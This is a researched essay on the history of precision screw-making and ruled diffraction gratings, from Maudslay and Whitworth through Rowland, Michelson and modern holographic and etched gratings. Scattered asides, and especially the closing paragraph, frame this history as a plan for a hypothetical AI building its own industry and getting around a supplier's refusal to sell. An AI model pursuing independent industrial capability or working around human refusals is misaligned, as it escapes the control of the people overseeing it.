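Most turners of the time held the cutting tool in their hands. Engineers generally made screws with a file, chisel and hammer, and each nut fitted only its own bolt. Henry Maudslay, who had trained at the Woolwich Arsenal and then run the workshop of the lockmaker Joseph Bramah, set up on his own in London in 1797. His screw-cutting lathe of about that date combined three devices. A slide rest clamped the tool and moved it with screws, so the cut no longer depended on a steady hand. A lead screw drew the slide rest along the work. Gears connected the lead screw to the spindle that turned the work, which fixed how far the tool travelled per turn.

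On a second lathe, of about 1800, Maudslay could cut many different threads from a single lead screw by changing the gears. The lead screw had 30 threads to the inch, and the lathe came with 28 gears of between 15 and 50 teeth. The thread it cuts is

threads per inch = 30 × (teeth on the lead screw's gear) / (teeth on the spindle's gear).

A 50-tooth gear on the lead screw and a 15-tooth gear on the spindle give 100 threads to the inch, the finest of the sample screws kept with the machine. Larger lathes followed, and the Henry Ford Museum's *Maudslay Production Lathe, circa 1800* puts the accuracy of one at several thousandths of an inch, roughly a tenth of a millimetre.

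### Making a first screw and improving it

Maudslay still needed a good lead screw. He tried most of the known ways of making one without copying an existing screw, and had most success with an inclined knife. He pressed the knife at a slight angle against a turning cylinder of wood or soft metal, and the angle made it travel along the cylinder as it cut a spiral groove. According to the Science Museum Group's *Machine-Screw thread making tool, by Henry Maudslay*, he used these soft screws as temporary lead screws for cutting permanent ones in steel.

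The knife's angle *θ* and the cylinder's diameter *d* determine the pitch:

pitch = π*d* tan *θ*.

For a cylinder one inch across and 20 threads to the inch, the angle is about 0.9 degrees. An error of one arc minute in setting it changes the pitch by nearly 2 per cent. The knife could therefore cut a fairly regular screw, but was unlikely to give it exactly the intended pitch.

Holtzapffel records how Maudslay then improved his screws. He turned the guide screw end for end, or used different parts of it, so that its faults fell in different places on the copy. He cut steel screws, made them into taps, used the taps to make dies, and used the dies to correct small errors in further screws. He also connected two guide screws with equal gears and joined their nuts with a hinged bar. The middle of the bar, which carried the tool along, moved the average of the distances the two nuts travelled.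 If one screw was four thousandths of an inch ahead at some point and the other two thousandths behind, the tool was only one thousandth ahead.

Maudslay used these methods to make a brass screw about seven feet long whose total length was wrong by less than a sixteenth of an inch, or one part in 1,344. Such a small error was hard to correct with gears. Holtzapffel calculates that correcting an error of one part in a thousand would require one gear with 1,000 teeth and another with 999, and that Maudslay's smaller error would have needed even larger gears.

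Maudslay used a lever instead. As the long screw carried the tool along, one end of a bent lever slid along a straight guide bar beside the lathe, and the other end could shift the tool slightly relative to its carriage. The arm touching the bar was ten times as long as the arm holding the tool. The lever had no effect when the bar was parallel to the tool's path, but if the bar was one inch out of parallel over the whole length, the lever gradually moved the tool back by a tenth of an inch.

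To remove a sixteenth of an inch, the bar has to be five-eighths of an inch out of parallel, which is ten times as much. The operator can set this roughly, because a mistake of a hundredth of an inch at the bar moves the tool by only a thousandth. The new screw then has the right total length, even though the old screw did not. But a straight bar spreads the correction evenly, so any unevenness along the old screw remains in the new one.

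### The test of 1810

Maudslay's friend John Barton was trying to make perfect screws by another method. He pulled the tool along with a chain or flexible band that wound onto a drum, and adjusted the total length of the screw by reducing the drum's diameter, but the band stretched, most of all when the greatest length was unwound.

When both men had done their best, each made a 15-inch screw with the same pitch. The screws matched along their whole length when placed side by side, and the makers considered them perfect. Because the methods were so different, the match must have seemed strong evidence that the screws were accurate. In 1810 they submitted the screws to Edward Troughton, a leading maker of astronomical instruments.

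Troughton used two powerful microscopes with cross-wires in their eyepieces as if they were the points of a pair of compasses. He compared the length of 20, 50 or 100 threads in one part of a screw with the length of the same number elsewhere. This required no standard of length, because he was comparing the screw with itself. He found both screws full of errors. The threads were coarser in some places than in others, and some were "drunk", with an irregular slope.

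Laying the screws side by side had shown only that any difference between them was too small to see with the naked eye, less than about a tenth of a millimetre. Neither maker could have improved his screw much further with this test, because he could not use it to tell a better screw from a worse one. According to Holtzapffel, Troughton's results led both men to try again, and both eventually succeeded. At least one of these new attempts seems to have grown out of the use of the two microscopes.

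Measurement therefore had to improve before manufacture could, but no one had to invent a new instrument. Astronomers already read their scales with microscopes of this kind, and Ramsden had used a microscope to set up his second lathe more than thirty years earlier. Maudslay and Barton were held back because the method had not yet spread from one trade to another, so an AI that knew the history would check its first screw under a microscope.

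Maudslay's most accurate screw was five feet long, with 50 threads to the inch, and its foot-long nut engaged 600 threads at once, which averaged their errors. Cantrell and Cookson (2002), in *Henry Maudslay & the Pioneers of the Machine Age*, report that it was meant for dividing the scales of astronomical instruments and won a government award of £1,000. The microscopes that exposed the faults in the earlier screws had also come from astronomy.

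### Whitworth's measuring machine and standard threads

Maudslay settled arguments about dimensions in his workshop with a bench micrometer he called the Lord Chancellor. It held the part between two flat steel faces, one moved by a fine screw. The screw had 100 threads to the inch and its dial had 100 divisions, so the operator could read a ten-thousandth of an inch. But the Science Museum Group's *Whitworth Measuring Machine* gives the instrument's accuracy as six thousandths of an inch. If both figures are right, its resolution was sixty times finer than its accuracy.

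Joseph Whitworth, who had worked for Maudslay in the 1820s, took the idea much further. He showed a measuring machine at the Great Exhibition of 1851 that he said could detect a difference of a millionth of an inch. A screw with 20 threads to the inch carried a wheel of 200 teeth, and a worm with a dial of 250 divisions turned the wheel. One division on the dial therefore moved the screw forward by

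1/20 × 1/200 × 1/250 = 1/1,000,000 of an inch.

The operator judged contact by touch. A small steel plate, the "feeling-piece", stayed up while the machine's faces just gripped it, and fell when they moved slightly apart. Research Press' *Sir Joseph Whitworth, Bart* points out that the machine compared a bar with a standard bar of nearly the same length, rather than measuring its length from scratch.

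The arithmetic gives only the machine's resolution. The Science Museum Group's *Micrometer type mechanical comparator*, an entry on an 1855 version, states that Britain's National Physical Laboratory has disproved Whitworth's claim. Small changes in room temperature would have been enough to spoil the measurement. A one-inch steel bar lengthens by about 11 or 12 millionths of an inch for each degree Celsius, so warming it by a tenth of a degree adds just over a millionth. For ordinary workshops Whitworth supplied a simpler machine that measured to one forty-thousandth of an inch (about 0.6 µm), still far better than callipers and a ruler.

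Before Whitworth standardised screw threads, every engineering firm chose its own, so a railway repair shop needed a separate set of cutting tools for each maker's engines. In *On an uniform System of Screw Threads* (1841), he argued that theory could not settle the best thread, because nobody could say exactly how much strength, power or durability a screw needed. He therefore collected bolts from the main workshops in England and averaged their threads. The angle between the sides of the thread averaged about 55 degrees, which he adopted for every size. Above one inch in diameter, he gave neighbouring sizes the same pitch to avoid awkward fractions.

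When Whitworth's paper was discussed, Joshua Field, Maudslay's former partner, said Maudslay had been the first to attempt uniform threads. Another engineer, Samuel Seaward, thought the plan good but hard to introduce in old firms, which already owned large stocks of screw-cutting tools. The plan succeeded, and the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Whitworth and Company Papers* notes that the standard remained in use into the 1980s. A shared thread makes screws from different workshops interchangeable, though not more accurate, and the hard part is persuading people to adopt it. An AI that built its own industry could choose its threads from the start, but if it bought parts from existing suppliers, it would have to accept theirs.

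### Who invented the screw-cutting lathe

Maudslay improved the slide rest and insisted on its use throughout his works, but he did not invent it. Cantrell and Cookson note that forms of the slide rest date from the fifteenth century, and that Dutch gun-boring mills at the Woolwich Arsenal had them in the 1780s, when the young Maudslay worked there. Much of his credit for the device comes from two Victorian writers, his former assistant James Nasmyth and the biographer Samuel Smiles, who called it Maudslay's invention, though Nasmyth admitted that calling Maudslay the inventor would give him too much credit.

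The lathe that cuts a thread by following a master screw is just as old. Battison traces it to the machine drawn in 1483, which also had an adjustable slide for the tool. The artist evidently did not understand the machine well, since the thread on the work winds the opposite way from the one on the master, which is impossible on a lathe of that design. The machine probably cut only wood. By about 1700 a member of the Wetschgi family, gunsmiths in Augsburg, had made a small brass instrument that cut threads in metal the same way.

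Roe accepted that slide rests and lead screws were older than Maudslay's work, but considered combining them with change gears to be his great contribution. Roe had heard that Ramsden made a small lathe with all three in 1775, but he could find no description of it and concluded that it could not have had much influence. Ramsden had described it in a 1777 pamphlet, including its sliding tool holder, guide screw and pair of gears chosen to alter the pitch. Maudslay's earliest surviving lathe is weaker evidence for his priority than it looks, because its gears are missing. Battison thinks they may have given only one fixed ratio, so that the operator had to change the lead screw to cut a different thread. In 1798, David Wilkinson of Rhode Island built a lathe that mounted and drove its screw in the same way as Maudslay's.

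Maudslay still deserves much of his reputation, because he built rigid, all-metal lathes for general engineering and trained many of the next generation of toolmakers, whereas Ramsden's lathe made one kind of small screw for one purpose. But several people reached the same design, so its invention did not depend on him alone.

### Sufficient steps and necessary steps

Arranged by date, the accuracies do not form a steady climb.

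| Date | Work | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1774 | Ramsden's second dividing engine | Under 1 arc second claimed, about 3 µm at the rim | Grace's Guide |
| 1776 | Wilkinson's 50-inch cylinder | Within an old shilling's thickness, perhaps 1 mm | Roe |
| About 1800 | Maudslay's production lathe | Several thousandths of an inch, roughly 0.1 mm | Henry Ford Museum |
| About 1800–1810 | Maudslay's seven-foot screw, before correction | Within 1.6 mm over 2.1 metres | Holtzapffel |

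The earliest entry in the table is also the finest, though one man's patient work on a single wheel is hard to compare with routine production. Still, the table suggests that much of the century's progress consisted of extending to larger objects and ordinary workmen the accuracy that instrument makers already had. Not every row represents a manufacturing generation that needed the one above it. Wilkinson did not need a dividing engine, and Holtzapffel's account of Maudslay's screws mentions none of Ramsden's.

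Ramsden started with hand tools and a simple lathe and reached a precision of a few micrometres, so the steps he took are sufficient for anyone with the same equipment and skill. A historical sequence like this cannot prove that the steps were necessary. Evidence of necessity has to come from people who tried to do without a tool and failed, as Watt did before Wilkinson bored his cylinders.

Makers produced long screws in several ways. Maudslay used an inclined knife, and Barton a band and drum. At Boulton and Watt's works near Birmingham, a workman named Anthony Robinson made a screw seven feet long and six inches thick with almost no machinery. He wrapped marked paper round a cylinder, punched the lines through, and cut part of the thread with a chisel and file. Then he cast a soft metal nut around it, fixed cutters to the nut and turned it by hand to finish the thread. All three men had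 to start with a reasonably true cylinder, and anyone who wanted an accurate screw also needed a way to check it. These two requirements are more plausibly prerequisites than any particular lathe.

Roe places most of the change in machine tools between about 1800 and 1840. He attributes its speed partly to new demand from textile mills, steam engines and railways, and partly to skill handed down from one toolmaker to the next. Ramsden took about fourteen years to go from his first attempts to his second engine, including the time spent finding out what would work. Another twenty years passed between his published lathe and Maudslay's. A lack of tools cannot explain that gap, since Ramsden had already built his lathe.

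## Historical case: ruling engines for diffraction gratings

A screw good enough for a lathe or a measuring machine was still too uneven to make a good diffraction grating. *Diffraction Grating Handbook* (Palmer and Loewen, 2014) traces gratings back to 1785, when the American astronomer David Rittenhouse made one half an inch wide with 53 openings. Over the next ninety years, Joseph von Fraunhofer in Bavaria, the Prussian instrument maker Nobert and the New York lawyer Lewis Rutherfurd each made finer ones. According to Harrison, Rutherfurd's best were about two inches wide, with some 35,000 grooves. Rowland and his successors then spent a century making ruled gratings wider and more regular, while others found ways to make gratings without a precision screw.

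### How a ruling engine works

In Rowland's design, a polished metal plate called the blank lies on a carriage that slides along straight guideways. A crank draws a diamond across the blank to make one groove, then lifts it and brings it back. While the diamond is off the surface, a pawl turns a toothed wheel on the end of a screw by a fixed amount, and a nut on the screw pushes the carriage forward by one groove spacing. A six-inch grating with 14,000 grooves to the inch needs 84,000 of these cycles. Rowland's engine took four days and nights to complete them, or about four seconds per groove.

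Physicists wanted wide gratings because width limits how finely a grating can separate wavelengths. The measure of this is resolving power, a wavelength divided by the smallest difference in wavelength that the grating can show. The American physicist Albert Michelson gives a formula for its upper limit (Michelson (1915), in *The Ruling and Performance of a Ten Inch Diffraction Grating*):

*R* = (*W*/*λ*)(sin *i* + sin *θ*),

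where *W* is the ruled width, *λ* the wavelength, and *i* and *θ* the angles at which the light arrives and leaves. Neither sine can exceed 1, so *R* cannot exceed 2*W*/*λ*. For a ten-inch grating in green light that is about 930,000, however closely the grooves are packed.

A grating reaches its limit only if the last groove is in the right place relative to the first. Suppose an engine positioned each groove by measuring from the one before, with a random error of 1 nm each time. After 100,000 grooves the typical error would be √100,000 nm, or about 316 nm, more than twelve times the tolerance of a millionth of an inch. To stay within the tolerance, each step would have to be right to 0.08 nm, which is less than the width of an atom. (An error that was the same at every step would do little harm, because it would only make the spacing slightly wider or narrower throughout.)

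A screw avoids this build-up because the carriage's position depends on how far the screw has turned in total, so a small mistake at one groove does not carry over to the next. The toothed wheel on the end of the screw returns to the same place after every turn, like the wheel of Ramsden's dividing engine, so errors in its teeth cannot add up from one turn to the next. However, these errors produce ghosts because they repeat with every turn.

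### How bright a ghost is

Suppose the screw has pitch *P* and displaces the grooves by up to *A*, in a pattern that repeats every turn. If the intended spacing is *d*, groove number *n* lies at

*x*ₙ = *nd* + *A* sin *θ*ₙ, where *θ*ₙ = 2π*nd*/*P*.

A grating produces several spectra side by side, numbered by their order *m*. In order *m*, light from each groove travels *m* wavelengths further than light from its neighbour, so all the waves arrive in step. Moving a groove by a whole spacing *d* would change its light's path by *m* wavelengths. Moving it by *A* sin *θ*ₙ therefore shifts the phase of its wave by

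*φ*ₙ = (2π*mA*/*d*) sin *θ*ₙ.

For a small shift, the wave *e*<sup>*iφ*</sup> is close to 1 + *iφ*. Writing the sine as two exponentials then gives

1 + (π*mA*/*d*)(*e*<sup>*iθ*</sup> − *e*<sup>−*iθ*</sup>).

The 1 is the true line. The other two terms act like two faint extra gratings with slightly different spacings, and each produces a ghost, one on either side of the line. A ghost's wave is π*mA*/*d* times as strong as the true line's. Brightness is the square of strength, so

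brightness of ghost / brightness of line ≈ (π*mA*/*d*)².

Palmer and Loewen credit this result to Rowland, who published it in 1893. The table applies it to a grating with 14,000 grooves to the inch.

| Periodic error | Ghost in first order | Ghost in fifth order |
|---|---|---|
| 1/300,000 inch (85 nm), as in Rowland's engine before correction | 2% | Error too large for the formula |
| A millionth of an inch (25 nm) | 0.2% | 5% |
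| 1 nm | 0.0003% | 0.0075% |
| 0.5 nm | 0.00008% | 0.002% |

The intensity of the ghosts varies with the square of the ruling error, so even the last improvements are worth making, since halving the error makes the ghosts four times fainter. Intensity also rises with the square of the order, so ghosts are brighter in the high orders, which physicists like because they spread the light further.

A ghost's distance from its line depends on the number of grooves ruled per turn of the screw. If the screw has 20 threads to the inch and the grating has 14,000 grooves to the inch, each turn rules 700 grooves, and in the first-order spectrum the ghosts lie 1/700 of the line's wavelength away from it. For sodium's yellow light that is 0.84 nm, not much more than the 0.6 nm between sodium's two yellow lines. An observer could easily mistake such a ghost for a real line.

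### Rowland's screw

In the late 1870s, a colleague at Johns Hopkins University told the physics department how hard it was to space grooves evenly. Rowland said it should not be very difficult, and the colleague challenged him to do it. According to Harrison, Rowland and his mechanic Schneider had a working six-inch engine two years later. In *Preliminary notice of the results accomplished in the manufacture and theory* (1882), Rowland wrote that mechanics everywhere had tried for over a hundred years to make a perfect screw and failed. He had tested his own screw to a hundred-thousandth of an inch and found no error, which he credited to the process rather than luck.

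Rowland published his method for making the screw in the Encyclopædia Britannica. For a screw nine inches long, he cut about twelve inches of thread on a bar of soft steel in an ordinary lathe. He then made a nut eleven inches long, split lengthwise into four segments that collars could draw tighter around the screw. He mounted the screw in a lathe, surrounded it with water whose temperature he held to within 1 °C, and ran the nut back and forth along it with emery and oil. Every ten minutes he turned the nut end for end. He kept this up for two weeks, gradually changing to finer emery, slower speeds and shorter strokes, and finished with fine silica powder or rouge. Finally, he cut off the ends, where the grinding was least even.

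In lapping, the screw and nut correct each other. A long, stiff nut that fits one part of a screw tightly will not move freely to another part unless the pitch, diameter and straightness are the same there, so the abrasive cuts most where the screw has errors. As with Whitworth's plates, neither part has to be accurate at the start.

Rowland considered the mounting of the screw harder to make than the screw itself. In his engine the periodic error came entirely from the graduated head that turned the screw, and before correction it was large enough to ruin every grating. A guide kept the nut from rotating, and he removed the error by rocking this guide in time with the screw.

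He could measure the engine's periodic error without a better scale. He ruled a short grating on glass, cut it in two, and laid one half over the other, shifted by half a turn of the screw, so that grooves too far forward lay over grooves too far back. Seen against the light, the pair showed dark bands, which were straight if the engine had no periodic error and wavy if it did.

By 1883 Rowland had ruled six-inch gratings with more than 90,000 grooves and resolving powers above 150,000. Their spectra were still full of ghosts, which Harrison attributes to the screws rather than the mountings. But the gratings showed so much more than earlier ones that physicists hardly complained.

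### Michelson's engine

Michelson began an engine for 14-inch gratings at the University of Chicago in about 1900. He expected to finish it in four or five months, according to Babcock (1986), in *Diffraction gratings at the Mount Wilson Observatory*. The engine's most successful years were 1906 to 1915. In 1950, Harrison's group at MIT was rebuilding it for the fourth time.

Michelson aimed to make the errors small and, above all, constant, then measure them and cancel them with correcting devices. He did not try to grind every error away, because long grinding rounds off the screw's threads. To measure the errors, he fixed one mirror of an interferometer to the grating carriage and used a pair of mirrors a set distance apart as a gauge. He moved the carriage by the length of the gauge, read the fringes to a tenth of a fringe, moved the gauge up and repeated. The gauge was a tenth of a millimetre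 long for periodic errors and ten millimetres or more for error of run. According to Babcock, Michelson had to work in such short steps because he had no light pure enough to form fringes over a long distance.

One of the resulting gratings had 11,700 grooves to the inch across 9.4 inches. Michelson put its resolving power at about 600,000, close to the theoretical 660,000 and four times that of Rowland's gratings of 1883. Nobody can check the figure now. One of his two large gratings warped because its blank was too thin. The other fell out of its case and broke into several dozen pieces while he was showing it to guests at a dinner for his Nobel Prize, in Harrison's account. (In Babcock's version, Michelson dropped it on a concrete floor after a first inspection.)

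In 1912 Michelson said that lapping his 20-inch screw had taken fifteen years. That cannot be literally true, because the engine was begun in 1900, and Harrison thought Michelson was emphasising its size. Harrison also heard from one of the Chicago workers that two later screws for the same engine, lapped with better methods, had needed only about three months of one man's time, spread over a year. Most of the earlier time therefore seems to have gone into learning how to do the job, which an AI that already knew the later methods could avoid. The three months are a better guide to how long the lapping itself takes.

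### The two engines at Mount Wilson

In 1912 George Ellery Hale, director of the Mount Wilson Observatory in California, decided that his new telescopes needed better gratings than anyone could supply. The physicist John Anderson, who had restored one of Rowland's engines, designed a machine for him that could rule an area of 40 by 60 centimetres. Now called the A engine, it produced some 85 gratings, most of them between 1920 and 1934. The best were as good as any in the world but measured only about 10 by 12 centimetres.

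Within ten years it was clear that the A engine would never rule large gratings of the quality the astronomers wanted. The base was not stiff enough, the heavy diamond carriage had serious faults, and the guideways were wearing. "The increase in size over earlier engines had been too great," Babcock concludes. In 1928 the observatory decided to replace the A engine with a smaller, more precise machine.

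Workers built the B engine between 1929 and 1934. They spent two years repeatedly heating and cooling its cast-iron base to make it stable. Extra workers could not have shortened this step, though a different material might have. They made the guideways and bearings from a special steel that they could harden without leaving stresses in it. Elmer Prall, the laboratory's toolmaker, cut and lapped a lead screw so regular that later tests of large gratings showed no error from it.

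The engine was still not finished. The end of the screw pressed against a bearing, and any unevenness there pushed the screw back and forth once per turn. The carriage also crept forward slightly after each step as the stress in the screw and nut relaxed. By 1948 the engine was performing "fairly well", in Babcock's words. The staff replaced the diamond carriage's rail in 1951 and added a device that disconnected the nut from the carriage after each step to stop the creep. The engine's large gratings of the 1950s came close to their theoretical resolving power.

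Babcock, who ran the laboratory from 1948 to 1963 after his father Harold, also recorded how few people did this work. It took at most a third of the scientist in charge's time, half of an optician's and all of one assistant's. Over the laboratory's fifty years, this came to roughly 90 person-years, plus help from the observatory's design office and machine shop. The long timescale therefore exaggerates the labour involved. A larger team could have tried several designs at once, although each trial grating would still have taken days to rule.

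Harold Babcock used one of Anderson's gratings to find two heavier isotopes of oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere. He and his son used gratings from the B engine to find the first convincing evidence that the Sun has an overall magnetic field.

One of the biggest improvements in gratings was ruling them in aluminium films, which required vacuum pumps rather than a better screw. Early makers ruled their grooves in speculum, an alloy of copper and tin so hard that it blunted the diamond, which had to cut about nine kilometres of groove on Rowland's largest gratings. In the early 1930s John Strong developed a way to coat telescope mirrors with aluminium in a vacuum, and then made thicker films for gratings. Aluminium is soft enough for a diamond to shape by pressing rather than scratching, and it reflects violet light better than speculum.

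### Damage and secrecy

A finished screw can still be ruined. Rowland's engines survived the Baltimore fire of 1904 with water damage, but a well-meaning custodian then heated their screws to cast close-fitting metal nuts around them. The screws buckled, and the engines did not run again until Anderson had new ones made in 1909. Rowland's method had been in print for more than twenty years by then, so the delay had more to do with finding someone able and willing to follow it.

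Harrison also records that the 20-inch Chicago screw mentioned earlier, which had errors of only seven millionths of an inch, was damaged in storage during the Second World War. It lay with its ends on blocks and nothing under the middle, and it sagged by about a ten-thousandth of an inch. The sag created a periodic error about forty times larger than a grating could tolerate without correction.

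Makers also had to repeat work that had already succeeded, because earlier makers' methods were kept secret or their equipment was lost. Nobert never revealed how he ruled his gratings. Rowland described his screw but not his engine, and his friends published the full design after his death. Henry Gale, Michelson's successor at Chicago, once refused to show his engines to a visiting physicist because an earlier visitor had apparently published one of Gale's tricks as his own. Fraunhofer's equipment disappeared when he died.

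The laboratory at Mount Wilson closed in 1963 because the privately funded observatory could no longer pay for it, just as the B engine was reaching the precision its builders had long wanted. The room still has a calendar turned to March 1964, according to Carnegie Science's *Object 21 Ruling Engines and Diffraction Gratings*.

### Designs that asked less of the screw

Rowland held that no workmanship is perfect, so the design must make up for its faults. Strong applied this rule in the engine he had completed at Johns Hopkins by 1950. Its two screws faced opposite ways, so that when both expanded with heat the effects cancelled. The screws moved the light diamond instead of the heavy blank, and the blank slid back and forth beneath it. Even if the guideways were slightly curved, the grooves came out parallel to one another. At twenty strokes a minute, the engine ruled 80,000 grooves in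 three days.

Harrison reduced the number of grooves instead. His echelle is a coarse grating with flat, step-shaped grooves, only 100 to 2,000 to the inch, which observers use at a steep angle in orders from about 100 to 1,000. It separates wavelengths as well as a fine grating of the same width, and he expected the ruling time for a 20-inch grating to fall from days to hours. But the echelle does not relax the tolerance, because ghosts depend on *m*/*d* and an echelle combines wide spacing with very high orders. Palmer and Loewen put the acceptable periodic error for an echelle at no more than a nanometre.

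Astronomers at the 200-inch telescope on Palomar Mountain needed a 30 by 40 centimetre grating, but nobody could rule one that large. In 1950 they mounted four smaller gratings from the B engine side by side and adjusted them until their spectra coincided. The sharpest images were slightly worse than those from a single grating on a smaller telescope, but the set stayed in use for 33 years.

A ruling engine that usually fails can still supply many observatories if it rules one good master, because copies can be cast from that master. The Bausch & Lomb Optical Company, which began making gratings in 1947, learned to make these copies accurately. The echelle in California's Automated Planet Finder telescope consists of two such copies, from a master ruled for two other spectrographs (*APF*, 2014).

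### Controlling the engine with light

The remaining approach was to use light waves instead of the screw to position each groove. Michelson had tried this early on, and in 1915 he was keeping it in reserve in case his screws proved inadequate. The method needs clear interference fringes across the whole width of the grating, but ordinary mercury lamps emit several slightly different wavelengths at once, and their fringes blur together as the distance grows. Clear fringes over the full width became practical only around 1950, when the physicist William Meggers developed a lamp containing a single isotope of mercury.

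Harrison used the new light in a device called the "commensurator", which compared two electrical signals. One came from the fringes and showed how far the carriage had moved, and the other came from a generator on the screw and showed how far it should have moved. If they differed by a fiftieth of a fringe, a motor corrected the screw. The device could detect errors of 0.2 millionths of an inch, or 5 nm. Harrison kept the screw because it was reliable over short distances, whereas the fringes were accurate over long ones but sometimes disappeared.

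By 1955 his group had Michelson's old engine ruling under the control of two interferometers, one for the groove spacing and one to stop the carriage from twisting. Mount Wilson's B engine followed in 1959 with a simpler system that could correct errors of a few thousandths of a fringe.

Measuring with light introduced a new source of error, because the wavelength of light in air depends on the air pressure. According to MKS's *Ruled Diffraction Gratings*, a pressure change of 2.5 millimetres of mercury, which is well within the range of ordinary weather, alters the wavelength by one part in a million. This would misplace a groove at the far edge of a 25-centimetre grating by 250 nm, ten times the tolerance, so the control system has to correct for changes in air pressure.

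Harrison built his next engine, also called B, by adding a diamond carriage to a commercial measuring machine from Moore. Bausch & Lomb took it over in 1968. In 1987 Loewen, Wiley and Portas reported in *Large Diffraction Grating Ruling Engine With Nanometer Digital Control System* that a new digital control system moved the engine in steps of 0.09 nm. They could no longer detect any ghosts, so the periodic error was below 0.5 nm, which is about 1/170 of Rowland's uncorrected error.

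MKS, which now owns the business, still rules gratings on Harrison's B engine and three others. One is an engine that Michelson designed in the 1910s. Its owners added laser control in 1990, which made it far more accurate by changing only how its position was measured. Another of the four, in use since 1953, has a control system that, in MKS's phrase, "simulates a perfect screw". Such an engine still needs a room whose temperature is steady to a hundredth of a degree, and a single ruling can take weeks.

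### Gratings made without a screw

Michelson also described a way to make gratings without a ruling engine. Where a beam of light meets its own reflection, the two form a stationary pattern of bright and dark layers. A photographic plate tilted across the layers would record them as parallel lines. The French physicist Aimé Cotton had made experimental gratings from such patterns in 1901, but light sources were too weak and impure for serious use, and photographic film was too grainy.

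Lasers and photoresist, a light-sensitive coating without grains, removed both obstacles in the 1960s. Neither came from the makers of ruling engines. To make what is now called a holographic grating, a technician splits a laser beam in two and lets the halves cross on a coated glass plate. They form bright fringes with a spacing of

*d* = *λ*/(2 sin *θ*),

where *θ* is half the angle between the beams. Blue light of 488 nm, with *θ* at 17 degrees, gives about 1,200 grooves per millimetre. A developer then dissolves the exposed photoresist and leaves grooves. No setting can make the spacing smaller than half a wavelength.

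All the grooves of a holographic grating form at once, so errors cannot build up across them, and there is no screw to produce ghosts. The exposure takes minutes to hours instead of days to weeks. But the fringes must stay still throughout, which requires a stable bench and still air, and the mirrors and lenses must be nearly perfect. The grooves also come out with a rounded, wavy profile. A ruling diamond can give each groove a slanted face that directs most of the light into one order, while a holographic grating usually needs further treatment with an ion beam to do the same.

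Electron-beam writing, a technique from chip-making, offers more freedom because a computer steers the beam over a sensitive coating and can draw almost any pattern. By 2012 such gratings could be 200 millimetres across or more. Zeitner, Oliva and colleagues describe one made for a spectrometer on Gaia, the European Space Agency's star-mapping satellite.

The beam can reach only a small field at a time, so the machine moves the plate and joins the fields. If every join is wrong by the same amount, the error repeats across the grating and the ghosts return. *High precision electron-beam-lithography for optical high performance applications* (Heusinger, Banasch and colleagues, 2017) reports this effect in gratings with fields 35 and 625 µm wide. The usual check, measuring the positions of test marks, was accurate locally but did not detect the small mismatch that mattered over the whole grating.

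They therefore used the ghosts to measure the mismatch. They made test gratings with different settings, shone a laser on each, and chose the settings that gave the faintest ghosts. The mismatch fell from about 5 nm to 1 nm or less, and the ghosts became almost a hundred times fainter. By the square law, a hundredfold drop in brightness implies a tenfold drop in error, to about 0.5 nm, which agrees with their simulation. Rowland had called ghosts the most sensitive test of a screw 130 years earlier, and the test also worked on this machine, which has no screw in its writing system.

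### How makers produce the best gratings now

The Wide-field Spectroscopic Telescope, a proposed 12-metre instrument, would need roughly 700 diffraction gratings. In *WST, the Wide-field Spectroscopic Telescope*, Bianco, Frangiamore and colleagues (2026) consider no ruled gratings and compare suppliers of two other types. In the first, laser fringes leave a pattern of varying density inside a thin layer of gelatin or plastic between two sheets of glass. In the second, a laser or electron beam draws the pattern, and a stream of reactive gas or ions etches it into glass.

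| Method | Largest size reported |
|---|---|
| Laser fringes recorded in gelatin | Over 400 mm |
| Laser fringes recorded in photoresist, then etched | About 1 m for gratings that reflect light, 450 mm for those that transmit it |
| Electron-beam writing, then etching | 280 mm, limited by the writing machine |

The suppliers calculate that etched gratings for the telescope's most demanding spectrograph could send more than 90 per cent of the light where it is wanted, though one supplier would first have to improve its etching. Bianco and colleagues are more concerned about making and testing hundreds of gratings on time than about precision. The target for one of the instruments is two gratings a day.

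Other makers etch grooves into single crystals of silicon. The gratings for a proposed ultraviolet space telescope have 6,000 to 9,000 grooves per millimetre with extremely smooth faces, according to *ESCAPE* (2026).

Ruling is still used where groove shape matters most. For a rocket-borne ultraviolet spectrograph, a team at the University of Colorado commissioned echelles made by two newer methods, lithography and electron-beam etching, from separate suppliers. Neither supplier met the specification (*CHESS* (2020)). The team still used a lithographic echelle on the first flight. But in tests, mechanically ruled echelles from two established firms outperformed all the experimental ones (*The re-flight of the Colorado high-resolution Echelle stellar spectrograph (CHESS)* (2016)), and the team used ruled echelles on the later flights. These tests are about ten years old, and etching has improved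 since. But in 2021 the *Extreme Precision Radial Velocity Working Group Final Report*, on instruments for finding planets, still recommended developing an alternative to diamond ruling for large echelles.

Makers still rule new types of grating. In 2026, *Characterization of a symmetric-facet dual-ruled grating for spatial heterodyne spectroscopy* described the first grating with symmetrical grooves of two different spacings on one plate. The diamond has to pass twice to form both sides of each groove, and the second pass seems to damage the ridge left by the first.

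The size of gratings is still limited. ANDES, a spectrograph designed for Europe's Extremely Large Telescope, needs an echelle more than a metre long that works at about −173 °C. No manufacturer can make one in a single piece, so the designers plan to use a row of four, much as Palomar's astronomers did in 1950. Thurairethinam, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ANDES, the high-resolution spectrograph for the ELT*, call the echelle the riskiest component of their spectrograph.

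### Steps skipped and tools added

Each new method removed some of the old requirements and added others.

| Method | What determines the spacing | No longer needed | Needed instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling under interferometer control | Wavelength of a lamp or laser, with a screw for the motion | A nearly perfect screw | Pure light, light detectors, electronic control |
| Holographic recording | Wavelength and angle of two laser beams | Screw, ruling diamond, guideways | Laser, photoresist, very accurate mirrors and lenses |
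| Electron-beam writing | Position of the beam and of the moving plate | Ruling diamond, laser fringes | Electron optics, vacuum, computer control, etching |

Holographic gratings, which are made with lasers, show that good gratings did not strictly require a century of better ruling engines. A laser can be built without Prall's screw, but it depends on knowledge of atomic energy levels, much of which physicists learned from the spectra that ruled gratings produced. An AI that already had this knowledge would need the laser but not the earlier gratings.

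The newer route is not always shorter, because it depends on more existing industry. Making Rowland's screw required soft steel, a lathe, emery and two weeks of grinding. A laser and photoresist require electrical and chemical industries, and an electron-beam writer requires much of what a chip factory does. An AI with no industry might therefore have good reason to begin with Rowland's method, even if it knew of better ones.

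With today's industry available, the AI could order most gratings from a catalogue, but large echelles would be harder to get. In 2009 the United States had one commercial source of large astronomical gratings, and a new master for a fine, high-resolution grating would have taken at least a year, according to *A New Solution for the Dispersive Element in Astronomical Spectrographs*. If that supplier refused to sell, the AI would have to build a ruling engine, join smaller gratings together, or get etching to work, which the Colorado team's suppliers had failed to do.

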